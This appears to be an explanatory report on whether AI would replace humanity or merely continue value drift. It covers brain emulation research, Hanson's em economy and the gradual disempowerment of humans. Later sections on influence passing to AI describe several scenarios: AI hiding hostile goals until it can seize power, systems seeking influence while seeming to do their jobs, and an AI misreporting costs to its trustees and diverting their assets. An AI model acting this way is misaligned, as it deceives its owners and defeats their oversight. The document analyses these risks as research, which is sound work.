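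These results need some caution. The 2020 study could not detect a shift that moved everyone's answers equally, though in the later study a model with no such shift fitted 83% of the sets acceptably. Mistakes in answering also look the same as wavering. Four years is also a short time. If a random 1% of people changed their minds for good in every two-year period, about 22% would do so at least once over fifty years of adult life. Short panels find little lasting change, but there is growing evidence that adults do change after major life transitions. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels to address this conflict.

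Fiction gives a more even result over a longer period. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) studied 10,830 works published between 1880 and 1999. The author's year of birth better explained 54.7% of the variation that time could explain, and the book's year of publication better explained the rest. Writers changed over their careers, but much less as they got older.

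Survey answers and novels are only indirect evidence about values, because opinions can also change when factual beliefs do. But if even people's opinions rarely change permanently, the values behind them probably don't change much either. So a large part of human value drift, and perhaps most of it, seems to happen because new people arrive.

### How AI newcomers would differ

This supports Hanson to some extent. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz describes conversations in which Hanson presents fear of AI as part of a broader fear of changing values and of the future. Commenters on Hanson's 2018 post asked why new AIs with new values should be a worse problem if human values change mostly through new humans. One reader answered that new humans are much more like previous humans than AIs would be. That may be right, but it only addresses how far newcomers are from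 their predecessors, and newcomers can differ in other ways.

Turnover among humans can only happen so fast. In a stable population whose adults live from 18 to 80, about one adult in 62 is new each year. Even if every new adult held some opinion and nobody older did, the opinion would take 31 years to reach a majority. Support for gay rights grew faster because people of all ages changed their minds, but such changes are never complete. A company can retrain a model and install the new version everywhere in a day. Offices, laws and habits would slow any transfer of influence to AI, but it wouldn't have to wait for children to grow up.

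New humans also inherit a lot. A child gets her genes from her parents and then spends about twenty years among people whose values she can adopt or reject. Even if she rejects them all, she will probably want friends and fear pain. People have sometimes cut off the cultural part of this inheritance on purpose, as Canada did when its residential schools took Indigenous children from their families. Those children lost much of their culture but kept their human nature. A language model is in roughly the opposite position, since it learns an enormous amount of human culture from text but has never had a human brain or a childhood. It also learns mostly from the minority of people in history who wrote things down.

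Endorsement only partly distinguishes replacement from drift. Old people often dislike what the young believe, but most are glad that there are young people, and many have raised children, so they endorse the process even when they regret the result. People could endorse AI successors in a similar way, and those who hope for a worthy successor already do. They have less opportunity to endorse a gradual transfer of influence, because each bank, council and ministry makes its own decision in order to save money, and nobody decides on the transfer as a whole.

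Reversing a change takes people who want to reverse it and have the influence to do so. After ordinary drift, the people in charge could go back to the old values, but they hold the new ones and mostly don't want to. After replacement, humans may want their influence back but no longer have the means to get it. Indians regained control of their country in 1947 partly because British rule had relied on Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did not need human work, humans would have no such leverage. A voluntary handover might include a right to take influence back, but that right would be useful only if the AI systems respected it or somebody could enforce it.

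The timing also matters to people who are alive now. In the same online argument about drift, one participant imagined a ten-year-old, Alice, who is about to be hit by a car. Bob tells her not to worry, because in twenty years she will be such a different person that her life isn't really at stake. The participant thought it was as absurd as Bob's advice to play down an AI takeover because values would have drifted anyway. The other side replied that Alice should be ninety, because if the car didn't kill her painlessly, she would die of something else within a few years.

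The better comparison depends on how soon ordinary drift would have changed human values as much as replacement would. If drift would take many centuries, as it would in either the random-walk or the pull-back model with small steps, humanity looks more like Alice as a child. It looks more like Alice at ninety if human values were about to change beyond recognition anyway. But neither comparison reflects that most people who lose out to drift die before it has gone very far. They had influence while they lived, and passed it on. In a fast replacement, forty-year-olds would lose their influence with half their lives left, and their children might never have any.

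### Four cases

In about sixty years, people born from this year onwards will probably hold most human influence. They are the same kind of agent as their parents, so this is turnover and not replacement, however much their values differ. The change in values counts as drift if the parents would not have accepted the new values. A mother who wants her daughter to think for herself has accepted in advance that her daughter may disagree with her, though she may still be dismayed by a particular disagreement.

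The loan officer's em is a harder case if, after the bank gives it her job, technicians edit it once so that it no longer minds working at night. If the em asked for the edit because it was always tired, its values have changed in a way it endorsed. If the bank made the edit without asking, the em's values have drifted. In both cases, the edit isn't replacement because it doesn't turn the em into a new kind of agent.

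The em's arrival is different because an em is not a flesh-and-blood human. If ems took over most influence from such humans, that would count as replacement. But the em had exactly the loan officer's values before it was edited, so the average closeness did not fall when it took her job. Suppose the bank now makes a thousand copies of the edited em and stops running unedited ones. No em's values change at this point, but the average among ems does, as it does when one generation takes over from another.

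Now suppose the technicians keep going, changing 1% of the original brain model at a time until, after a hundred steps, none of it is left. Each step lowers the closeness by 0.004, so it falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Each step looks like drift, because every version is very similar to the one before. But the final version is as unlike a human as the AI systems in the table, and if many such ems held most influence, the world would be in the same position as if those AI systems had taken over. Calling this replacement would require saying at which step it happened, and there is no more reason to choose step 50 than step 49.

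Asking the em doesn't help much, because each version might approve of the next small change even though the original would have been horrified by the hundredth version. This report defines drift by what the original would reject, so her values have drifted a long way. If each version instead judged only its own successor, no total change would ever count as too great.

An AI trained on human text that takes over human jobs is plainly a new kind of agent, but replacement also requires that the AI's own values come to shape what happens across most of society. If an AI takes over a loan officer's job and the bank's directors can still overrule it, the officer's influence has gone to the directors, who are human. After replacement, the values the AI learned from text might be quite close to ours or very far from them. The word "replacement" covers both cases, so anyone who cares only about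 values should want to know which it is.

An emulated human mind could be re-engineered into an alien one by steps too small to notice, so replacement and drift can differ only in degree in how far the new minds are from ours and how much they inherit from us. Speed is also a matter of degree, since a transfer of influence can take any length of time. Harm to the living ranges from a lost promotion to a lost vote, but killing people is different in kind from outvoting them.

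Replacement and drift differ in kind on endorsement and reversibility, because these differences follow from the definitions of the two terms. A society can choose to be replaced, but a change it chose would not be drift. Humans who have drifted still have the influence to change course, while humans whom AI has replaced do not, even if their values have stayed the same. But a difference in kind is not necessarily more important than a difference in degree. A society that deliberately handed its influence to faithful emulations would have been fully replaced, yet it might keep more of what it cares about than a society that drifted for a thousand years.

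## Emulated minds as the middle case

Emulations are a useful middle case between humans and other AI because they would have human minds but run as software, which anyone with spare hardware can copy, edit or delete. Giving them influence would preserve human values only if somebody can make faithful emulations and they stay faithful. If competition eroded human values even in minds that started out human, protecting those values would take more than keeping other AI out of power.

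### How to make an emulation

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) describes brain emulation as scanning a brain, decoding its circuits, and running the result on a computer with a real or virtual body. The usual scanning method works only on dead tissue. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons.

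A connectome leaves out much of what a working model needs. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each neuron among the missing information. Researchers therefore also need a model of how each kind of cell responds to its inputs, which they fit to recordings from living brains. The commonest simple model treats a neuron as a leaky container of charge:

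τ · d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *R* · *I*(*t*)

Here *V* is the cell's voltage, *V*₀ its resting voltage, *I* the current arriving from other cells, *R* the cell's resistance, and τ a constant that sets how fast the charge leaks away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the cell fires, sends a signal to its neighbours and returns to its resting voltage.

The computer then has to solve such equations for every neuron and pass the signals between them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one modern graphics chip could do the arithmetic for a mouse brain, but that the model would need one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the chip holds.

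An emulation would start with the values of the person it was copied from, because the scan copies them along with everything else. Whatever makes a mother worry about her daughter is somewhere in the wiring and chemistry of her brain. A model that reproduced all of it would choose for the same reasons she does, and nobody would have to write her values down or even know what they are. Engineers who build other AI have to instil values by training and then find out whether it worked.

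The strength of this argument depends on how accurate the copy is. In the comments on the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader pointed out that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers prune them or add noise, and thought brains would probably be as robust. Another replied that random errors tend to cancel out but systematic ones don't, and that perhaps a microgram of LSD in the brain is enough to change the state of the whole system. A third asked whether an increasingly poor copy of a human would lose its values or its abilities first. Nobody knows. The order matters because the bank would have no use for an em that had forgotten how to assess a loan, but it might still employ one that had only stopped caring about her daughter.

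### What researchers have built so far

No one has emulated any animal to the standard this argument needs. These figures come mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All, in about ten individuals | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
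| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | Tiny areas, in patients |

Research on the worm C. elegans suggests that a wiring map alone is not enough to emulate a brain. Biologists published the worm's connectome in 1986, but OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, can so far reproduce only basic crawling, not the worm's ability to learn or follow a scent. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, adds simple sensing and a realistic zigzag movement. Part of the difficulty is that neurons also influence each other through chemicals that spread outside the mapped connections. When researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs, the signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict.

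Emulating the fly brain has gone better. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues modelled over 127,000 of the fly's neurons, using the same simple equations for every cell. They fitted only the overall strength of a connection, setting it so that a strong taste of sugar would drive the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube at about 80% of its maximum rate. When they compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, including some in which they switched neurons on or off in living flies, 91% were right. That is impressive for a model with no hormones and no spontaneous activity. But the tests covered feeding and grooming, which are among a fly's most fixed behaviours, so they provide little evidence about the traits that make one fly different from another.

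In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this brain model to a virtual fly body, and its chief executive announced the result as an upload. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy", which looks like the brain model's earlier score on laboratory predictions rather than a test of the virtual fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the body could already walk, groom and feed. Every 15 milliseconds Eon read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and translated it into a command such as "turn left". A short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Hanson, who advises Eon, reposted another adviser's complaint that the company had made the claim without good evidence.

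The virtual fly also lacked a nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In September 2026, Google Research and its partners published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord. The map contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and hobbyists soon used it to make virtual flies play video games. Mineault found that most of these demonstrations don't run the full loop from sensing to movement. For example, the fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had overlearned a single track and hardly used its eyes.

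Existing models of mammal brains are large, but none is a copy of an individual's brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, which its makers assembled from databases of cell types and pathways. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain on 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so simulating about five minutes of brain activity would have taken around ten hours. According to the Asimov Press essay, the team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show cells, and gave each neuron 600 connections, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. Researchers in Germany have since shown that a network the size of the human cortex can run on their JUPITER supercomputer.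 Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* repeats the physicist Thomas Nowotny's comment that simulations the size of a brain are still not simulations of the brain.

Emulating a particular person would require mapping her brain at a resolution of about 10 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or over two billion terabytes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates about half that and notes that the wiring information would fill only a few petabytes. Recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. But costs are falling fast. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that just having people check the map of a mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion. Max Schons, who wrote the Asimov Press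 essay, now thinks the whole mouse map could take about five years and cost $100 million. The savings come from swelling the tissue so that ordinary light can resolve it, labelling each neuron with its own colour, and using better tracing software. If he is right about the mouse and costs grew in proportion, a human map would cost between $120 billion and $300 billion, depending on whether the cost scales with the number of neurons or the volume of tissue.

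Even a perfect map of a brain would not directly show how its cells behave. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that no foreseeable technology will record every neuron in a living mouse brain, let alone a human one, so researchers would have to learn from small animals how to infer what a cell does from how it looks. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. Schons expects a human emulation in the next few decades. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a change in funding could move either date a lot.

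### Hanson's forecast

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, uses standard economics to work out what would follow if emulations ("ems") became cheap. A firm can train one em as an accountant and copy it a million times. It makes another copy whenever the copy will earn more than its hardware costs to rent. Each copy lowers accountants' pay slightly, so the copying continues until wages barely cover the hardware. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall within a factor of about four of that cost. Pre-industrial farmers lived near subsistence for a similar reason, though they needed many years to raise another worker. Ems would also live near subsistence, but without hunger or sickness, and would spend their little leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings.

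The typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human, and the economy would double every few weeks. Extrapolating from the eras of foraging, farming and industry, Hanson guesses that the em era would last only a year or two before something else followed. A typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years, or 40 to 80 generations if a generation is 25 subjective years. If values followed the free random walk described earlier, they would typically end up six to nine steps from where they began.

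### Selection among copies

Employers could shift the values of ems as a group by choosing whom to copy. Hanson expects most wages to go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Their members would be as exceptional as today's billionaires and Olympic champions, work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, and tend to be more religious and conscientious than we are. Short-lived copies would do most of the work. An em would split in the morning, and the copy would do a task for an hour or a day and then end. Many people would call that dying, but Hanson thinks ems would see it as a part of their lives they chose not to remember.

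Such attitudes could spread quickly. Suppose that one em in a thousand doesn't mind ending after a task, and that employers make 10% more copies of these ems than of others in each round of copying. The ratio of these ems to the others then grows by 10% each round, so they become the majority after 73 rounds. If a round takes a week, that is less than a year and a half. Human families with the same advantage in each generation would need about 1,800 years.

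Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that selection would also favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a talk that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he compared them to social insects. When a worker bee dies for the hive, her relatives still carry her genes. An emulation that sacrifices itself loses even less, because the other copies share its memories and character, and the group can restart it from a saved file. In a short summary of the paper, Altair and Sotala attribute most of a superorganism's advantages to easy copying and the ability to preserve individuals with useful traits. For example, a firm can save a loyal manager as she is on a good morning and start every day with that saved version.

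Shulman thinks the abilities and internal coordination of such groups could make them more likely to override human values, but could also help the world solve coordination problems. For example, two rival states might both trust inspectors copied from one person whom they had both tested. Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, treats the argument as extra support for Yudkowsky's expectation that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world, an expectation Hanson rejects.

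Selection alone can only choose among people who have been scanned. A clan of workaholics could still be funny, care about its friends and be moved by music, as many workaholics are today. It need not be miserable either. In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns against assuming that emulated workers would feel as we would if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again. Hanson goes further and expects most of them to find life worth living, because productive people tend to be happier. Even so, a world run by such people would serve the values of lazier or less obedient people rather badly.

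### Editing and outsourcing

Editing could take emulations outside the human range. Hanson expects only modest edits at first, because brains are complicated and nobody understands them well enough to redesign them. These edits might enlarge some brain regions and shrink others, and he thinks ems would be more likely to lose some of their interest in art, sex or parenting than to lose a whole capacity. But this lack of understanding would limit changes to emulations less than changes to biological brains. A firm could make ten thousand random small changes to ten thousand copies, keep the one that worked best, and repeat, without learning why the changes worked. Over many rounds this could produce the wholly re-engineered em described earlier, even though each change only made it slightly better at its job.

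Bostrom described another route in his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*. Suppose a company sells time on a specialised arithmetic program for less than it costs to run the part of the loan officer's em that can add. She buys the time and switches that part off. By the same reasoning, according to a passage quoted in *Technology will destroy human nature*, she could hire a professional module to phrase her thoughts. Eventually she could hire another program to examine her goals and make her decisions. Some ems would prefer to do their own thinking, as some people prefer to grow their own vegetables, but an em on near-subsistence wages couldn't afford to. The ems who outsourced most would earn most and make the most copies of themselves.

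An emulated mind, or em, might eventually be reduced to a collection of programs that buy services from each other. If those programs were not conscious, no one in the economy they made up would be. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines, as an extreme case, a society richer and more intricate than any today, full of structures far more intelligent than we are, but with no beings whose welfare matters. He compares it to a Disneyland without children. This could happen without anyone wanting it, through each em trying to save a little on its running costs.

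The argument has two weak points. It assumes that separate programs would do better than a whole mind, though Bostrom grants that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly human, which he sees no strong reason to expect. It also assumes that the programs would lack experience, which nobody knows how to check. People have already handed arithmetic to calculators and navigation to their phones without becoming less conscious, but they still choose where to go, whereas in Bostrom's scenario they eventually hand over those choices too.

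### Competition from other AI

An emulation could also lose its job to other AI without any change in its character. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work, even if engineers distill them by training smaller programs to imitate them. Much of the brain handles functions that a job like accounting doesn't use, such as balance and digestion, and all of it evolved to run on cells.

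Hanson's forecast avoids this problem by assuming that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, so the em economy doubles many times before other AI catches up. He based this assumption on how slowly AI seemed to be progressing when he wrote. Other AI has advanced much faster since, and now looks likely to reach human ability before ems arrive.

Hanson has a second reason to expect human-derived minds to last, which depends less on timing. Large old systems are hard to replace because so much else has adapted to them, as with the width of railway tracks. He thinks the most entrenched features of human minds would last longest: those that support social life, serve as shared standards, or are common to most mammals. This would favour minds of human origin in jobs such as negotiating, managing or judging disputes, where a worker has to fit in with many others who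 think in the same way. An accountant who is bad with people would be easier to replace than one whom all the clients trust.

That argument seems right about emulated minds that deal mostly with each other or with humans. It is weaker if other kinds of AI can learn the old standards, and language models already learn human conversation, law and manners from text. A program that can pass for a colleague gets most of the benefit of sharing those standards without having a human mind. Human customs could therefore outlast human minds, and the survival of those customs would not show that anyone still cared about their purpose.

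### Building emulations first

Some people concluded that humanity should try to build emulations before other kinds of advanced AI. Emulations would begin with human values, we would have a rough idea of how they behave, and their arrival might change the world more gradually. They could also work on alignment much faster than humans. A team running a thousand times faster would do a thousand years of work in one year.

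Bostrom replies in *Superintelligence* that a second transition would still follow. Emulations would sooner or later build other AI more capable than themselves, so humanity would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of AI. Let *p* be the risk of disaster if we go straight to advanced AI, *e* the risk from the arrival of emulations, and *q* the risk when emulations later build advanced AI. Building emulations first is safer only if

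(1 − *e*)(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*

If *p* is 20% and *e* is 10%, then *q* has to be below about 11%, so the emulations would have to cut the risk from AI nearly in half to make up for the risk they brought. They might manage it, since running faster than us would give them much more time to think. But that speed would also help any of them who wanted to build AI quickly, and competition between emulations would be harsher than between today's companies. The case for building emulations first is therefore strongest for people who think going straight to AI would very probably end badly.

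The research could also bring about what it was meant to prevent, because scientists who understood some of the brain's methods, but not enough to copy a person, could use them to build brain-like AI with no particular person's values. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* accepts that this would be much easier than emulation, and argues for mapping human brains early for that reason. If complete maps were already stored, emulation would follow soon after brain-like AI became possible, and with secrecy and luck the world might get a few years with only emulations. The essay concedes that a map alone would not be enough to emulate anyone.

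*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* finds the safety case for emulation weak even apart from the race with AI, because emulations aren't obviously more trustworthy than AI and might teach us little about human values that we couldn't learn more cheaply from living humans. By its very rough estimate, investing $100 million in emulation before advanced AI would reduce existential risk by only 0.003 percentage points per billion dollars. Most of that benefit comes from futures in which a worldwide halt on AI gives emulation time to mature. Schons forecasts that emulation will take a few decades, so the halt would have to last about that long.

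## How influence could pass from humans to AI

If other AI arrives before emulations, it will compete for influence with living people rather than with copied human minds. The worry is that people would lose, because AI would do the work better or for less, and because influence goes to whoever does the work. The first reason has better support than the second.

### Why AI could win the work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI can increasingly decide what to calculate, whereas people have to decide that when they use a calculator. They also list advantages that don't depend on AI being cleverer. A bank can copy a program as easily as it could copy an em, never has to let it rest, and owes it no minimum wage or pension contributions. Even the expectation of AI could speed up the change. A student who thinks programs will soon assess all loans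 won't train for the job, and the resulting shortage of loan officers gives the bank another reason to buy the program.

Good wages today are weak evidence against the forecast that influence will pass from humans to AI, because wages could rise at first even if the forecast is right. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers help people at some jobs and take over others. At first the help has the larger effect on wages, which rise as computers improve. Eventually the takeover can have the larger effect, and wages then fall as fast as computer prices do. A loan officer might earn more while a program only handles her paperwork, because she has time for more clients. Once it can do her whole job, no employer has a reason to pay her more than the program costs. If, for illustration, the program cost $50,000 a year and its price halved every two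 years, the ceiling on her pay would drop to about $1,600 within ten years.

In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2014) calls falling wages the most robust of his three predictions. He argues that once machines can do everything people do equally well, stopping employers from using them would take "significant coordination", and inventing work for ourselves would seem crazy. His third prediction, which he considers more speculative and easier to prevent, is that human values won't be the only ones shaping the future.

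### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company. These institutions also can't run without people, which gives them a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

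In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. A café serves coffee because its customers can pay for it, mostly with wages from other businesses that need their work. If those businesses switch to AI, the customers lose their wages and the café no longer has a reason to open. Investors would then earn more by building whatever the AI-run businesses buy, such as computers and power stations.

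People could get richer even as they lost influence over the economy. If human spending started as the whole economy and then doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, people could buy twice as much as before, but their share of its output would fall to a tenth. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if people could no longer afford necessities, for instance because data centre operators outbid households for land and electricity.

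The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread without benefiting any human. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. People then found that other companies' models would adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The example is only partly convincing, since Sydney spread because humans found it fascinating.

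Human culture could lose influence without withering. Kulveit and colleagues compare its possible future to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more elaborate art and reach more people than before, but have little influence in the countries around them.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers and police can refuse orders. When Communist hard-liners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, which helped defeat the coup. A government with automated police would not face this risk, and with good enough surveillance it could break up a protest before it began. If AI drafted and interpreted its laws, they could also become too complicated for citizens to follow without AI.

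Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions might fail to correct each other. A government could solve the café's problem by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them, and it could threaten to cut their payments. The companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Officials who wanted to resist would also worry about falling behind rival countries that automated faster.

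The strength of this argument depends on how far institutions treated people well because they needed them. Rich countries look after many people who will never work, but pensioners vote, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one. Norway discovered a large oil field in 1969 and is still a democracy with a generous welfare state, but it was a democracy before it had oil and still taxes a large working population. Good institutions can therefore outlast some of the need that produced them, but these cases are weak evidence about a state that doesn't need its people at all. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how fast the process would go, and they say nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

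### How this differs from a seizure of power

In the usual story of a sudden takeover, AI systems hide hostile goals until they are strong enough to act on them together, which takes a good deal of coordination. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett complains that people picture a billion copies of a model as one agent, when the main difficulty of a coup among humans is getting many individuals to act at once. Copies of one model might coordinate more easily than army officers do, but he is right that anyone telling this story has to explain how they would do it.

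Humans could lose influence gradually without any AI system plotting to take it. Inspectors could check every system for hidden goals, find none, and miss the loss completely. A government would also find less support for reversing gradual automation than for shutting down a rogue program, because reversing it means giving up something that many people find useful and profitable.

Humans could also lose influence gradually and then lose the rest suddenly. In another scenario of Christiano's, quoted in Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, some automated systems begin to seek influence for themselves while appearing to do their jobs. Then something goes wrong in many places at once, and an automated corporation "may just take the money and run". By then, society relies too heavily on such systems to recover. AI could seize power much more easily if people had already given it most of the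 important posts.

People could also lose influence without AI gaining any. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that humans can lose this ability through AI disruption alone. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and mostly recovered within roughly half an hour, while automated programs traded rapidly with one another. Nobody wanted the crash, and it served no program's goal. If a whole economy behaved that way, humans would lose influence without AI's values replacing theirs. Much of what *Gradual Disempowerment* describes could turn out like this, with competition, rather than anyone's values, determining what happens.

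### A firm that belongs to pensioners

In a hypothetical packaging firm with no human staff, an AI chooses the products, negotiates with suppliers and lobbies the local council. A pension fund for retired teachers owns all the shares, and the fund's human trustees can replace the AI at any time. The AI makes far more decisions than any teacher, but its influence is delegated, meaning that it acts on the teachers' behalf. If the teachers decided to accept smaller pensions in exchange for a cleaner river, the firm would clean up the river. If the firm instead kept polluting because the AI cared more about growth, the AI's influence would be independent, meaning that it was acting on its own values.

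We can better test whether AI has replaced anyone by asking what would happen if the owners changed their minds. Counting the decisions AI makes can't show whether it has.

Delegated influence can become independent even if no shares change hands. The trustees know the firm mainly through the AI's reports. If the AI exaggerated the cost of cleaning the river, they might vote to keep polluting and believe the choice was theirs. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone (the principal) relies on an agent whose interests differ and whose work is hard to check. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) applies the economics of this problem, and the law on agents and their duties, to AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision.

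An agent that is hard to check can earn an "agency rent", a gain beyond the pay it would need for the work. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents. He thought ordinary rents would be enough, since AI systems could accumulate them until they had more influence than humans. If the AI at the packaging firm diverted 1% of the teachers' remaining assets each year into a fund of its own, and both funds otherwise grew at the same rate, it would own half of the total after 69 years. At 5% a year, this would take 14 years. A single audit could end the scheme if the auditors understood what they found.

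A reader, Wei Dai, objected that AI agents competing for work should bid these rents away. Carlier and Davidson answered that this would require something close to perfect competition, which hardly ever exists. But they also corrected their text, which had said that AI agents would inevitably earn rents, to say that they could.

Hanson doubts that cleverer agents serve their owners worse. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he notes that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest losses. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and sees no reason to think the child would do better with stupid ones. Christiano replied that the standard models assume an equally rational principal, which a twelve-year-old is not. He also argued that the trouble comes from competition, because once a neighbouring king has brilliant ministers, the child has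 to defer more and more to his own to keep up. This seems a good reply, since it explains how the child could lose influence even if all his ministers were better than the old ones.

Hanson accepts that AI agents have to be paid if they use real resources. He also accepts that they could save their earnings and eventually control most capital, depending on the market and the property rules. He doesn't think they would have to cheat anyone to do so.

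Whether AI can own anything is partly a legal choice. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts and hold property, as corporations can. They use game theory to argue that current law leaves humans and AI in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would badly harm both. An AI with property and trading partners would have something to lose from such a conflict. Kulveit and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, listing restrictions on AI ownership among the ways to slow the loss of human influence. The choice between these proposals depends on whether conflict or the loss of human influence seems the greater danger, since owning property would give AI both a reason to keep the peace and independent influence.

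### Whether property and law would protect people

Hanson thinks people worry too much about AI's values and too little about its respect for the law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks what people would look for in a country to retire to. Most would want friends nearby, low prices and protection from theft, and few would consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. He argues that humans will be in the position of retirees once AI is vastly more capable than we are. They could live well on their property as long as AI systems kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves.

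Barnett similarly expects that humans will become economically obsolete but will have time to prepare for a comfortable retirement, and that the legal system will change a good deal to accommodate artificial minds. In *Chalmers Reply #2* Hanson adds that older generations could use enforceable contracts to pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He considers this much easier than proving that no later AI will ever have values we dislike.

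Neither Hanson nor Barnett claims that humans would keep most of the influence. Hanson promises humans a "comfortable if not central place", and Barnett expects artificial minds and people who have upgraded their own thinking to hold most wealth and political power. They are responding to the fear that AI would rob or kill us, but they largely agree with those who hold this fear that influence follows competitiveness.

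Even the comfortable retirement depends on somebody enforcing the law. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* observed that property is a social and political convention. The best argument for Hanson's view is that robbing one group of owners alarms the others, which is partly why pensioners keep their houses although no employer needs them. But a law can single out one group. Under a federal policy of dividing up tribal land, Native Americans lost about 90 million acres between 1887 and 1934, nearly two-thirds of what they had held, while other Americans' titles remained secure. Workers also respect pensioners' property partly because they will be old themselves, a reason AIs would not have.

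Wealth seems to protect comfort better than it protects power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of the families remained very rich. Christiano (2014) suspects in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* that the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI will have very long-lasting effects. If he is right, human owners might do better than the aristocrats did, but this would do little for the many people who start with almost nothing.

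### Obedient AI and human jobs

If every AI system did what its owners wanted, AI could do all the world's work without humans losing their influence. The packaging firm, for example, would clean the river whenever the teachers asked. Honest AI advisers might also warn people that they were losing influence and help them agree on a response. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests and stay competitive.

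But the teachers' firm, like the bank, has rivals. If another firm's owners care only about profit, it can keep polluting, charge less and take the teachers' customers. The trustees then have to choose between protecting the river and protecting the pensions, even though both firms' AI systems are perfectly obedient. Humans have faced this problem for centuries and have partly solved it with laws that bind every firm. That solution requires a state that responds to its citizens, so the other arguments depend heavily on the one about the state.

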